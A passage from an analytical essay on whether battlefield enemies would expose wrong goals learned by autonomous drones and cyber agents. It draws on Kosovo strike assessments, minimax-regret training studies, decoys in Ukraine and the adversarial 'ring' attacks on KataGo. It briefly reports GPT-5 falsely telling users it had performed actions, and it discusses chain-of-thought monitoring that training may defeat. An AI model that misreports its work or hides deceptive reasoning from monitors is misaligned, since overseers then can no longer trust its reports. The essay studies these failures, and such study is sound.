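The rows do not all measure the same thing. The June briefing did not specify whether its figures were for vehicles destroyed, damaged or merely attacked, and a "successful" strike in September could have left a vehicle repairable. *Newsweek* took its figures from a military team that had inspected the sites. Its figure of 14 matches the number of tanks among the 26 wrecks, and the other 12 were self-propelled guns.

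The Independent reported that investigators checking 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns found 26 wrecks and had several sources for another 67 hits. They also identified 19 duplicate reports and nine strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. Across all types of target, the U.S. Department of Defense counted 25 strikes on decoys. The department reported that roughly 60% of claims were confirmed, but the chart in its report shows 974 out of 2,155, or 45%.

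Investigators on the ground disagreed about what the missing wrecks meant. General John Corley, who led NATO's assessment, said his team had found extensive evidence that Yugoslav forces quickly removed damaged vehicles. The team behind *Newsweek*'s figures found no drag marks. *Disjointed War* doubts that the Yugoslavs removed many wrecks, because they had few heavy transporters and little reason to risk them under air attack. Under an arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, but it was at odds with NATO and may not have reported truthfully.

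A mistake about a single strike can last for years. On 12 May 1999 Haun bombed a long metal barn in south-eastern Kosovo. Intelligence had placed Serbian tanks in the village, and muddy tracks led to the barn from earth banks like those that sheltered tanks elsewhere. After the attack he saw the same yellowish-green smoke that other pilots had reported from a building full of military vehicles. He believed the strike had succeeded for more than a decade, until he visited the farm in 2010. The family told him that the Serbian troops had left the day before the attack and that the barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. The signs he relied on had all been genuine but out of date. Witnesses at the other sites he visited confirmed his reports of vehicles he had seen directly.

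The Kosovo evidence concerns human pilots, who knew what they were supposed to attack and could answer questions afterwards. A team of 67 specialists went through the mission reports day by day and still confirmed fewer than half of the claims. Investigators of an autonomous drone would face the same kind of uncertainty about what it had hit before they could ask why it had attacked, though the uncertainty should be smaller today because sensors have improved. By 2004 Haun was flying with a camera that often let him tell a man from a woman by their walk.

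Even with better cameras, an air force can misjudge its success by measuring the wrong thing. Haun argues that the tank count was the wrong measure for Kosovo because effective air power makes an enemy hide his tanks, which leaves fewer to destroy. NATO wanted to stop Serbian forces from driving out Kosovo's Albanians, but its strikes on those forces did not achieve this. An air force could make a similar error with the corridor drones by counting the emitters they destroy. It would then be judging the drones by their own proxy goal, and their results would look better the more decoys the enemy set out.

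### Evidence that burns or stays with the enemy

Much of the evidence in Kosovo disappeared because nobody reached it in time. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the site visits came more than a month after the fighting ended. During the campaign, analysts who got pictures of a site two or three days after a strike found it extremely difficult to work out which aircraft and weapon had caused the damage. Several types of weapon often hit the same target, which made it nearly impossible to assess any one type.

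An attack drone that works as designed destroys itself and any memory it carries. One that fails will often come down on enemy ground. A drone could transmit its records during the flight, but jamming may cut the link, and a constant signal would help the enemy find it.

The records that come back may understate how often drones leave their posts. In an invented example, 100 reusable corridor drones fly in a week, and 20 of them chase a decoy. The enemy has placed guns around the decoy, so only four of those 20 return, while 60 of the other 80 do. The air force has records from 64 drones, and only about 6% of them show a drone leaving its post, although 20% of the fleet did so. The flights that would reveal the wrong goal are the most likely to end in a loss, and the air force will correctly attribute those losses to enemy guns.

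A cyber agent leaves no wreckage, and an intruder who controls part of a network may be able to delete or alter the network's logs. If the agent runs on a large language model, investigators may have its written reasoning, which a drone's neural network does not usually provide. CNAS considers this reasoning a promising way to catch misaligned behaviour, because it sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. But training a model not to produce such statements may only hide the problem. The agent's report to its users is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, sometimes told users that it had performed actions when its reasoning contradicted this.

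### A decoy that keeps working

People who expect enemies to expose wrong goals can reasonably reply that an enemy who keeps using a decoy keeps causing losses, until the owner has to ask why the drones fall for it. In Haun's experience of Kosovo, a tactic rarely worked for more than a few days before the other side adapted. The U.S. Department of Defense also reported that Serbian deception had much less effect once NATO forces learned how to deal with it. However, the department was assessing its own campaign, and Haun saw more decoys as the war went on, which suggests that the Serbs still found them worthwhile.

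Armies now have more ways to respond. Ukrainian officials say their long-range drones tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). Russia has painted military trucks with zebra stripes so that they no longer resemble the images used to train Ukrainian drones, but developers can retrain the drones once new patterns appear (Euromaidan Press, *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, 2026).

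Asking why the drones fail does not guarantee the right answer. Ukraine's GMLRS rockets performed worse and worse for three years, and electronic warfare remained a good explanation throughout. Retraining could even make a wrong goal harder to find. If developers teach the corridor drones to ignore a particular decoy, the drones may learn to destroy every emitter except that one. The losses would stop and the developers would conclude they had repaired a sensor fault, but the drones would still leave the corridor to attack a genuine radar that threatens nobody.

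The reply is more convincing if the enemy becomes careless. A commander who discovers that the drones chase any transmitter has no reason to pay for good imitations, and may start setting out ordinary radios whose signals are nothing like a missile radar's. A drone could not reasonably mistake such a radio for a missile radar. If the drone's receiver then passed a bench test, fooled sensors would also be an unlikely explanation. The air force would need a recording of the radio's signal, and it would need several such incidents to be confident of the pattern, which it would not get if the enemy saved the trick for an important attack.

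## Which situations an enemy has reason to create

People who expect enemies to expose a wrong goal assume that an enemy who can choose the agent's situations will choose ones where the wrong goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler case, in which a program called an adversary picks the situations an agent trains on. Some adversaries remove a wrong goal almost completely and others don't reduce it at all, depending on how they score the situations. Real enemies have limited resources and interests of their own, so they choose differently from either kind.

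### Training for the average and training for the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is the fullest study of the question. It compares two ways of choosing training situations. Ordinary training draws them at random from a fixed mixture. The alternative uses an adversary to search for situations in which the agent has high regret, and trains the agent on those.

The alternative method goes back to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). In that version, a second agent helps the adversary, whose score is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. A situation that defeats both agents adds nothing to the adversary's score. The adversary does best when the first agent fails where the second succeeds, a point *PACE* (2026) also makes, so it has reason to find situations that are hard for the first agent but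 still possible.

The 2025 study calls each possible situation a level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy (a complete rule for what the agent does) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training there gives the agent no reason to drop the proxy goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return for the intended goal by more than some amount C, where returns run from 0 to 1. The researchers write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share once the agent is in use. They worry most about cases where α is near zero and β is near one.

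Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training. Real training never finds a perfect policy, so the theorem assumes only that the agent's average return ends within a small margin, ε, of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that meets this standard in training but still pursues the proxy goal in use, where its return is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof uses an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This agent loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the total, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the margin. With invented values of 0.01 for α, 0.02 for ε, 0.8 for C and 0.9 for β, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in use. The theorem shows that ordinary training can accept such an agent, but not how often training will produce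 one.

Theorem 2 concerns training for the worst case. Here the agent tries to minimize the largest regret that any adversary could find:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where π is the agent's policy, Λ is the adversary's mixture of levels and G is the expected regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst case is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including whatever mixture it meets in use. A wrong goal that costs more than ε on any level can't survive, because the adversary would choose that level.

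The researchers also prove the reverse, that worst-case training would accept any agent that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mixture. An air force that doesn't know what its enemy will do would want such an agent.

Even in theory, the guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, so training in a simulator without silent batteries gives no assurance about silent batteries. The guarantee also weakens when the adversary fails to find the worst level. If the best level it finds produces 0.05 less regret than the worst level would, the bound on the agent's regret rises by 0.05.

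### Three maze tasks

The researchers tested both kinds of training on a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares.

In the first task, the mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese. The cheese sat in the top left corner in the non-distinguishing levels and could be anywhere in the distinguishing ones. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The researchers made the dish easier to learn by giving it six layers of the agent's input and the cheese only one. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most levels had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake wasted time collecting spares.

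In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training produced a wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1%. Below those thresholds, the agents still did well on familiar levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in unfamiliar ones, so they had not simply lost their skill. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun would have been too little for the corner and chest tasks. In the dish task, at the lowest shares of distinguishing levels, ordinary training did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

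The simpler of the two adversary designs sampled levels at random and kept the 4,096 with the highest regret for the agent to train on. The more flexible one also made copies of the kept levels, each with 12 small changes. In the corner task, every adversarial method prevented the wrong goal when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. When given the best possible return on each level, the flexible adversary prevented the wrong goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

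In the main experiments, neither adversary could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, they had nothing to amplify, and the agents learned the wrong goal. The researchers then let the flexible adversary move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, and it prevented agents from learning the wrong goal even when the share started at zero. This is the best experimental support for the view that enemies expose wrong goals. A battery commander who switches off his radar also, in effect, turns a non-distinguishing situation into a distinguishing one.

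The adversary also needs a good estimate of regret. Outside a toy maze, nobody knows the best possible return, so the practical version of the method used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level. In the chest task, this estimate was so poor that the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. With only three chests to find, agents rarely did well by chance, so their highest return was well below the best possible one, and levels with high regret looked merely difficult. Researchers were still working on better estimates in 2026, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

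### An adversary that only lowers the score

An adversary can be much simpler than this. The basic example in *COvolve* (2026) is a "minimax adversary", which picks whatever level gives the agent the lowest return. The lowest return comes from a level that no agent could solve, and regret on such a level is zero, so a minimax adversary may not describe an enemy as well as it seems to.

The 2025 study covers this kind of adversary in an appendix. An agent trained only to do as well as possible on the worst levels has no reason to earn more elsewhere than the best return available on those levels. If the best available return on some level is zero, any behaviour meets that standard. Theorem 4 formalises this and implies that an agent can fully satisfy such an adversary while still pursuing a proxy goal.

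The researchers changed their adversaries to score each level by how little the agent achieved instead of by the agent's regret. In most settings of the corner task, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were then unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on the familiar kind of level, probably because they received rewards too rarely to learn.

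The experiment therefore doesn't show a skilful agent keeping a wrong goal, and only the theorem establishes that one could. The adversary's choice of levels is more useful for the military question. When the cheese is behind a wall, an agent fails whether its goal is right or wrong, so an onlooker can't tell which goal it has.

### What the enemy gains and what it costs him

A battery commander is more like the adversary built to lower the score than the one built to increase regret. He wants the aircraft in the corridor to be lost, whether or not better drones could have saved them. Unlike either program, he uses up money and equipment and brings harm to his own side when he creates a situation.

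In an invented example that combines the two, the enemy's payoff is 1 minus the owner's return minus the enemy's cost, with everything on a scale from 0 to 1. The enemy can choose among four situations for the corridor drones.

| Situation | Best possible return | Actual return | Regret | Enemy's cost | Enemy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real radar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Decoy emitter | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
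| Mass jamming | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Civilian radar in the enemy's own city | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The enemy picks the decoy, which makes the drones act on their wrong goal, even though he has no interest in finding out what that goal is. If the drones had the intended goal, they would achieve 0.8, the decoy would be worth only 0.15 to him, and he would use jamming instead. He chooses the decoy because the drones have the wrong goal. To that extent, people are right to expect enemies to seek out situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one.

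Jamming is better for the enemy than the decoy if it costs less than 0.15. It reduces the drones' return to 0.1, so it is worth 0.9 minus its cost. The cost may be that low for an enemy who is already running jammers against other weapons. He would then choose jamming, and drones with either goal would do equally badly, so the wrong goal would stay hidden.

Because the actual return equals the best possible return minus the regret, the enemy's payoff can also take this form:

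payoff = (1 − best possible return) + regret − cost

The first term measures how hopeless the situation is, and the second measures how much the drones' own faults add. The enemy weights the two terms equally, whereas an adversary that seeks regret counts only the second. The decoy's payoff of 0.75 is 0.2 from the difficulty of the situation plus 0.6 from the wrong goal, minus 0.05 for the transmitter.

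The enemy may therefore never have reason to exploit a milder wrong goal. With jamming at its original cost of 0.4, decoys are the better choice only if the wrong goal makes the air force lose more than 0.35 to them. Drones that lost 0.3 to decoys would still have a serious fault, but the enemy would do better to jam them.

Jamming may become less effective as drones make more decisions on board, which would favor the decoy instead. If the drones could still achieve a return above 0.25 under the heaviest jamming, the decoy would be the better choice even if jamming were free. Designers who protect a drone against crude attacks therefore give the enemy more reason to look for subtle ones.

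Russian troops in Ukraine already make this kind of calculation. They have set up fake firing positions along roads in occupied territory, with uniformed mannequins on pickup trucks beside mock machine guns, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026). The decoys are probably meant to deceive Hornet-2 drones, which Russian military bloggers describe as able to identify targets on their own and resistant to electronic warfare. There are no reliable data on whether the mannequins work, and a drone that attacks one may have mistaken it for a person rather than learned a wrong goal.

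*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a War on the Rocks article by a former soldier at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, proposes that a decoy is worthwhile if the opponent spends more on it than the deceiver did, or if it gives the deceiver freedom to act. In the air, Russia's unarmed decoy drones cost less than $10,000 each and can draw interceptors worth several hundred thousand dollars or more. On the ground, a high-end inflatable vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, while a small attack drone costs about $400 before its payload and special sensors. An emitter meant to use up such drones would have to cost a fraction of $400, and the author found no record of anyone using one that cheap.

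The article's second test matters more for the corridor drones. Even an expensive transmitter would be worth its price if it drew the drones away while a battery shot down aircraft. The author has seen Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but his account of how deception affects automated classifiers is only a proposal. He expects any advantage to be brief because opponents retrain.

An army that faces both piloted and autonomous drones may choose not to exploit a weakness in the autonomous ones because doing so would help the human pilots. The patterns painted on Russian trucks, for example, make the trucks far more conspicuous to human pilots and do nothing against thermal sensors, according to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026). The paint targets a weakness in sensing, though, so it would not test a drone's goal.

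### Failures that the enemy leaves alone

The last row of the table has the highest regret and the lowest return, so both kinds of adversary program would choose it. The enemy never creates this situation, because he would have to let the drones bomb his own city.

Enemies provoke errors that help them. They have reason to avoid provoking errors that harm both sides, and often those that harm third parties whose goodwill or trade they need. The errors seen in war are therefore a biased sample of those the agent would make, and they underrepresent some of the worst.

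The United States once chose not to exploit an enemy's weakness for fear of wider harm. In 2003 the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies planned a cyberattack to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and cripple his government's financial system before the invasion of Iraq. Officials halted the plan because they worried that the damage would spread through the Middle East to Europe and perhaps to the United States, according to The New York Times' *Halted '03 Iraq plan illustrates U.S. fear of cyberwar risk* (2009). The case didn't involve a learning agent, but an attacker with the same fears would also avoid exploiting an agent's errors.

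Suppose banks use cyber agents to protect their customers' money, and in every exercise the agents succeed by disconnecting any partner bank that shows signs of an intrusion. The agents learn the goal "cut off suspicious partners". When an enemy attacks one bank, pursuing this goal looks like good defence. But if signs of intrusion appeared at hundreds of banks at once, the agents would cut all the connections and stop all payments, which customers need. A criminal who wants to steal money, or a state that trades through the same payment system, has good reason not to cause this, so enemies could attack constantly for years without anyone seeing how the agents would behave in that situation.

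A clean record in combat is therefore weak evidence about such cases. The corridor drones might fly for years without attacking a civilian radar only because nobody has presented them with one.

The owner can create these situations in a simulator. There, an adversary that maximizes regret can lure the drones to a civilian radar without hurting anyone, and it will do so once it finds that this produces the most regret. This search is most useful for finding the failures that a real enemy avoids triggering, if the simulator includes cities and the training score accounts for the people in them.

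### An enemy that wants an atrocity

Some enemies might want the drones to kill civilians, because the pictures would turn opinion against the drones' owner. This weakens the claim that enemies avoid such failures. In the example, the radar in the enemy's own city was worth 0.1 to him, so its propaganda value would have to be more than 0.65 to make the radar a better choice than the decoy. Only an enemy who cared very little about his own people, or expected a great deal from the pictures, would choose it.

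The enemy's payoff changes if other people bear the harm. Suppose the enemy could lure the drones to a civilian radar in a country friendly to the drones' owner, with a diplomatic penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.9. With the drones' return still at zero, the payoff would be 0.7 before any propaganda. A propaganda value of just over 0.05 would make this the enemy's best choice.

Events around the Baltic Sea in 2026 resemble this case. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports near the borders of Estonia and Finland, and some of its drones came down in neighbouring NATO countries. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station in March. In May another crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia, and the political crisis that followed led Latvia's prime minister to resign. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) reports that Russian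 officials quickly presented the crashes as proof that Ukraine threatened the region, and that former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested the Baltic states invoke NATO's mutual-defence clause against Ukraine.

It is less certain whether Russia meant to send the drones there. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials said it did, and that Lithuania's foreign minister said Russia was "deliberately" redirecting them. But Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) said in March that it was unclear whether Russia was steering the drones or only jamming to protect its ports, with the strays as a side effect. Some targets were as much as 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far enough for a small navigational error to become a large one. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight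 drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reported that drones were still straying into the Baltic states in November, when NATO scrambled jets after at least four crossed the border in one night.

Harm to third parties did not make Russia stop. Russia either sought the harm, if the diversions were deliberate, or accepted it and later used it, if they were accidental. The harm fell on Ukraine's supporters, whose goodwill Russia had already lost. American officials in 2003, by contrast, feared for their own economy and their allies' economies.

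The propaganda had mixed results. Baltic officials warned that repeated incidents could wear down support for Ukraine, but they continued to blame Russia. The case provides no evidence about wrong goals, because a drone misled about its position suffers a capability failure.

An enemy may also endanger civilians for plain military reasons. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines a force that makes an autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology caused a similar error with a printed plastic turtle, which Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty from many angles. An enemy could use patterns like the turtle's without access to the weapon, by changing what its sensors detect.

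Kwik argues that legal responsibility for the deaths should pass to whoever caused the error if they could foresee the harm. That would give the enemy another reason not to cause it, but only if others can establish what he did and he cares about the consequences. While the law remains unclear, each side could accuse the other of being the attacker. The issue already matters in Ukraine, where electronic warfare makes incoming missiles miss their targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*

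Harm to civilians therefore deters an enemy from provoking a failure only if he suffers too, through deaths among his own people, lost trade or the hostility of countries he needs. Failures that hurt both sides, such as escalation or the collapse of a shared payment system, are the most likely to remain unseen, because their propaganda value can seldom make up for the harm to the enemy himself.

### What the guarantee needs from the owner

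Even if an enemy created every distinguishing situation, this would meet only part of what Theorem 2 requires. The theorem also assumes that the agent then trains on those situations and is reliably rewarded for pursuing the intended goal in them. The researchers acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in just these rare cases. A maze program can always detect whether the mouse reached the cheese, but after an engagement an air force may not know whether the agent achieved the intended goal, and may also lack the records needed to build a new exercise.

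It would also have to distinguish high regret from bad luck. In the chest task, even with perfect records, the adversary mistook high-regret levels for difficult ones when no agent had yet done well on them. An air force whose drones have never beaten a particular decoy would also lack a good result for comparison. Its analysts could conclude that 0.2 is about the best any drone could achieve against that decoy, when a drone with the intended goal would have achieved 0.8.

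The guarantee weakens further if the agent can't see which situation it is in. Suppose the drones can't tell a well-made decoy from a real battery, and a wrong guess either way gives a regret of 0.6. They minimize their worst-case expected regret by attacking half the time, which makes it 0.3 whether the target is real or a decoy. An adversary can always produce that 0.3, so training that minimizes only worst-case regret creates no pressure to correct a wrong goal that causes a regret of 0.3 or less in other situations.

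*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning can stall because the adversary keeps choosing levels on which regret can't fall any further. Similarly, a real enemy with good decoys could keep an air force's engineers working on a choice that no drone can make reliably, and they might never ask what the drones would do near a civilian radar.

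## How opponents find flaws, and what repair achieves

An enemy with good reason to exploit a wrong goal still has to find it. The agent's owner then has to correct the goal rather than just the failure that exposed it. Nobody has measured either process in combat. The best measurements come from the board game Go, where researchers repeatedly attacked a program far stronger than any human player and tested the repairs.

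In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and it plays better with more visits.

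### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But the attacker lost to human amateurs, because it had learned to exploit one opponent's weakness and very little else.

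The researchers found a simple weakness before they found the serious one. They trained an attacker that won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, using about 20 days of computing on a single V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack.

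This time the attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo failed to protect the ring, and the attacker captured it. The ring attack still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

Wang and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against an agent than perfect play on both sides would allow:

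exploitability(π) = max over a of u(a, π) − v

Here π is the agent, a is an opponent, u(a, π) is the opponent's average result and v is the result under perfect play. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and perfect players would each win half their games. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against the agent, exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for a game with about 10^172 possible positions, and a battlefield is more complicated still, so an attacker's failure to find a weakness does not prove that the agent has none.

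### What ordinary play had missed

KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 chip, nearly all of it spent playing an opponent exactly as strong as itself. Wang and colleagues expected this to have removed any weakness that was easy to find. Go programmers had seen hints of the one that remained, because similar programs had struggled with rare positions in which a group of stones forms a loop, but nobody appears to have turned this into a reliable way of winning.

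A likely reason is that good players don't try strategies that lose to amateurs. KataGo faced strong opponents, including itself, which tested how it responded to strong play.

Something similar could happen to the corridor drones. An army that has spent years fighting human pilots will have learned tricks that work on them. It may never try leaving a cheap transmitter in an empty field, because a pilot would ignore it. The drones' attraction to emitters would then be discovered only by accident or through a deliberate search for tricks that ought not to work.

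### Unlimited games against a frozen copy

The attacker needed far more access to KataGo than an ordinary opponent has. It began with random play and would have learned little by losing every game to the strongest version, so the researchers started it against an earlier version and moved it to stronger ones as it improved. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish the program's whole training history. Each version stayed fixed while the attacker practised against it, so what the attacker learned about that version stayed true.

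The attacker could also query KataGo's network. Whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it used that network to predict the reply. With 600 visits per move, it could examine hundreds of continuations that included KataGo's likely replies. In a follow-up study by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, one attacker won 81% of its games with this kind of search and 13% without it.

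A battlefield enemy has few of these advantages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a battery commander can think of 200 tricks to try on the corridor drones and needs five engagements to judge each one. He may need 1,000 engagements to find the trick that works, and he risks his battery each time. The Go attacker lost nothing by failing, and every game ended with a clear result, but the commander may see a drone turn away without knowing why.

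The drones are frozen in that their software doesn't change between updates. The time between updates depends on the owner, and the fast cycles in Ukraine suggest that it may be short. The commander can't query the drones' network unless his side captures a working drone or steals the software.

He has other advantages, though. He can do anything that is physically possible, while the Go attacker could only place stones or pass. He may also be able to practise on a substitute. The ring attack worked on other leading Go programs without further training, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among them. An enemy who trained his own drones in similar exercises might find that they had learned a similar wrong goal, and could then look for ways to exploit it without going near the front.

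Finding the ring attack took a great deal of computing, but human experts then learned it and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. A state that found such a weakness in a laboratory could give its soldiers a one-page instruction for exploiting it.

The Go results therefore support the view that a very capable agent can have a weakness that makes it lose almost every time an opponent exploits it. They are weaker evidence that constant fighting will expose the weakness quickly. An enemy with a research programme and a good substitute for the drones could find it in months, while one who relies on soldiers' observations might take much longer.

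### Repair and renewed attack

KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions with a ring already on the board. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the trick.

Tseng and colleagues found that the repaired program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained that attacker against the repaired program, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had used. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

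They also found a different weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a retuned ring attack to the program's training. The researchers retuned the ring attack again, and the new version, with a larger, oblong ring, beat the May 2024 network more than half the time.

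Their most thorough defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. The attacker then practised against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new attacker, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended KataGo. This attacker had met none of the intermediate versions, but it won 81% of its games.

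The table shows how some of these attacks performed at different search depths. The figures come from the two studies, except the 27%, which comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| State of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| No repair, 2022 | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
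| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retuned ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retuned ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on positions from the later attacks too, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |

All the attackers in the nine-round series, and the new one, used rings that differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. A human player barely notices these differences and can defend against every version equally easily. An experienced player can also explain the defence to a novice. KataGo learned to deal with each ring it met but did not learn the general rule.

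A similar pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but when the attacker trained again, it found a new weak point that accounted for most of its successes. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran two eight-generation contests between attacking and defending robot software, and failures kept recurring. It recommends testing each new version against old opponents as well as the latest one.

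### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's announcements for 2025 and 2026 report stronger and faster networks but do not mention the ring attack. The largest change came in August 2026, when the main training run began switching to transformers, the type of network used in large language models. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against ring attacks.

The switch may help, but it probably doesn't remove the weakness by itself. Tseng and colleagues had suspected that KataGo's older type of network was to blame, so they built a Go program around a transformer. Ring attacks beat it too. Their program was slightly weaker than the best humans, and the 2026 networks are much stronger, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers now think self-play is a likelier cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a method of judging groups that works almost everywhere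 but fails badly on rings.

A human has also beaten KataGo in an official match, though with a two-stone head start. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months and observed that it does not take desperate risks even when behind.

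He appears to have won by playing well, not by using a ring or a similar trick. In the deciding game he focused on securing territory and avoided aggressive fighting. His success suggests that a skilled opponent can learn a lot about a program's habits by studying it, but it doesn't show that he would have found the kind of hidden weakness Wang and colleagues found.

### A misjudgement, not a wrong goal

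KataGo's weakness is a capability failure, not goal misgeneralization. The program plays to win, as its designers intended, but loses because it misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe. The win rates are therefore not evidence of how often agents learn wrong goals or how hard those goals are to correct.

A wrong goal might be easier to correct. Better-chosen training situations worked well in CoinRun and the maze tasks, but there the researchers could vary the situation freely and reward the right behaviour every time. In Brown and Young's experiments, however, retraining did not erase the agents' earlier preferences.

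As in Go, owners tend to fix only the particular failure they were shown. Repair is another round of training, so it can leave the agent's goal as ambiguous as the original training did. For example, corridor drones that have learned to ignore one decoy may still pursue every other emitter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 possible goals fit everything the drones have been taught, and only one of them is the intended goal. An exercise in which half of these goals would lead to the wrong behavior rules out eight. Four such exercises, each ruling out half of the goals that remain, leave only the intended one. Ten versions of the same decoy might rule out none, because all 16 goals could lead to the same response to each. Even the four good exercises would correct the drones only if training made them follow the intended goal.

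Developers can hold back some situations from the retraining to test whether it corrected the goal or only patched a symptom. Suppose the drones chase 90% of decoys of ten kinds, and the air force retrains them on six of those kinds. If they then chase 2% of decoys of those six kinds but 85% of the other four, the developers have only patched the symptom. A fall to about 5% on all ten would be much better evidence of a corrected goal. A new kind of decoy might still work, though, just as a new attacker defeated KataGo after it had beaten a series of others. A more demanding test would have a separate team devise its own decoys without having seen the earlier ones.

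Owners can sometimes block a failure without correcting the agent. The rule against early passing did this for KataGo and weakened it only slightly. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither used search, and 461 when both did. A similar rule could keep the corridor drones within 15 kilometres of the aircraft they protect, so that they no longer chase distant transmitters. They would still chase nearby ones, and they could not attack a real battery 20 kilometres away. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in the text that AI agents read, also found that built-in limits on an agent's inputs protected it better than detectors, which an attacker can keep testing until an attack succeeds.

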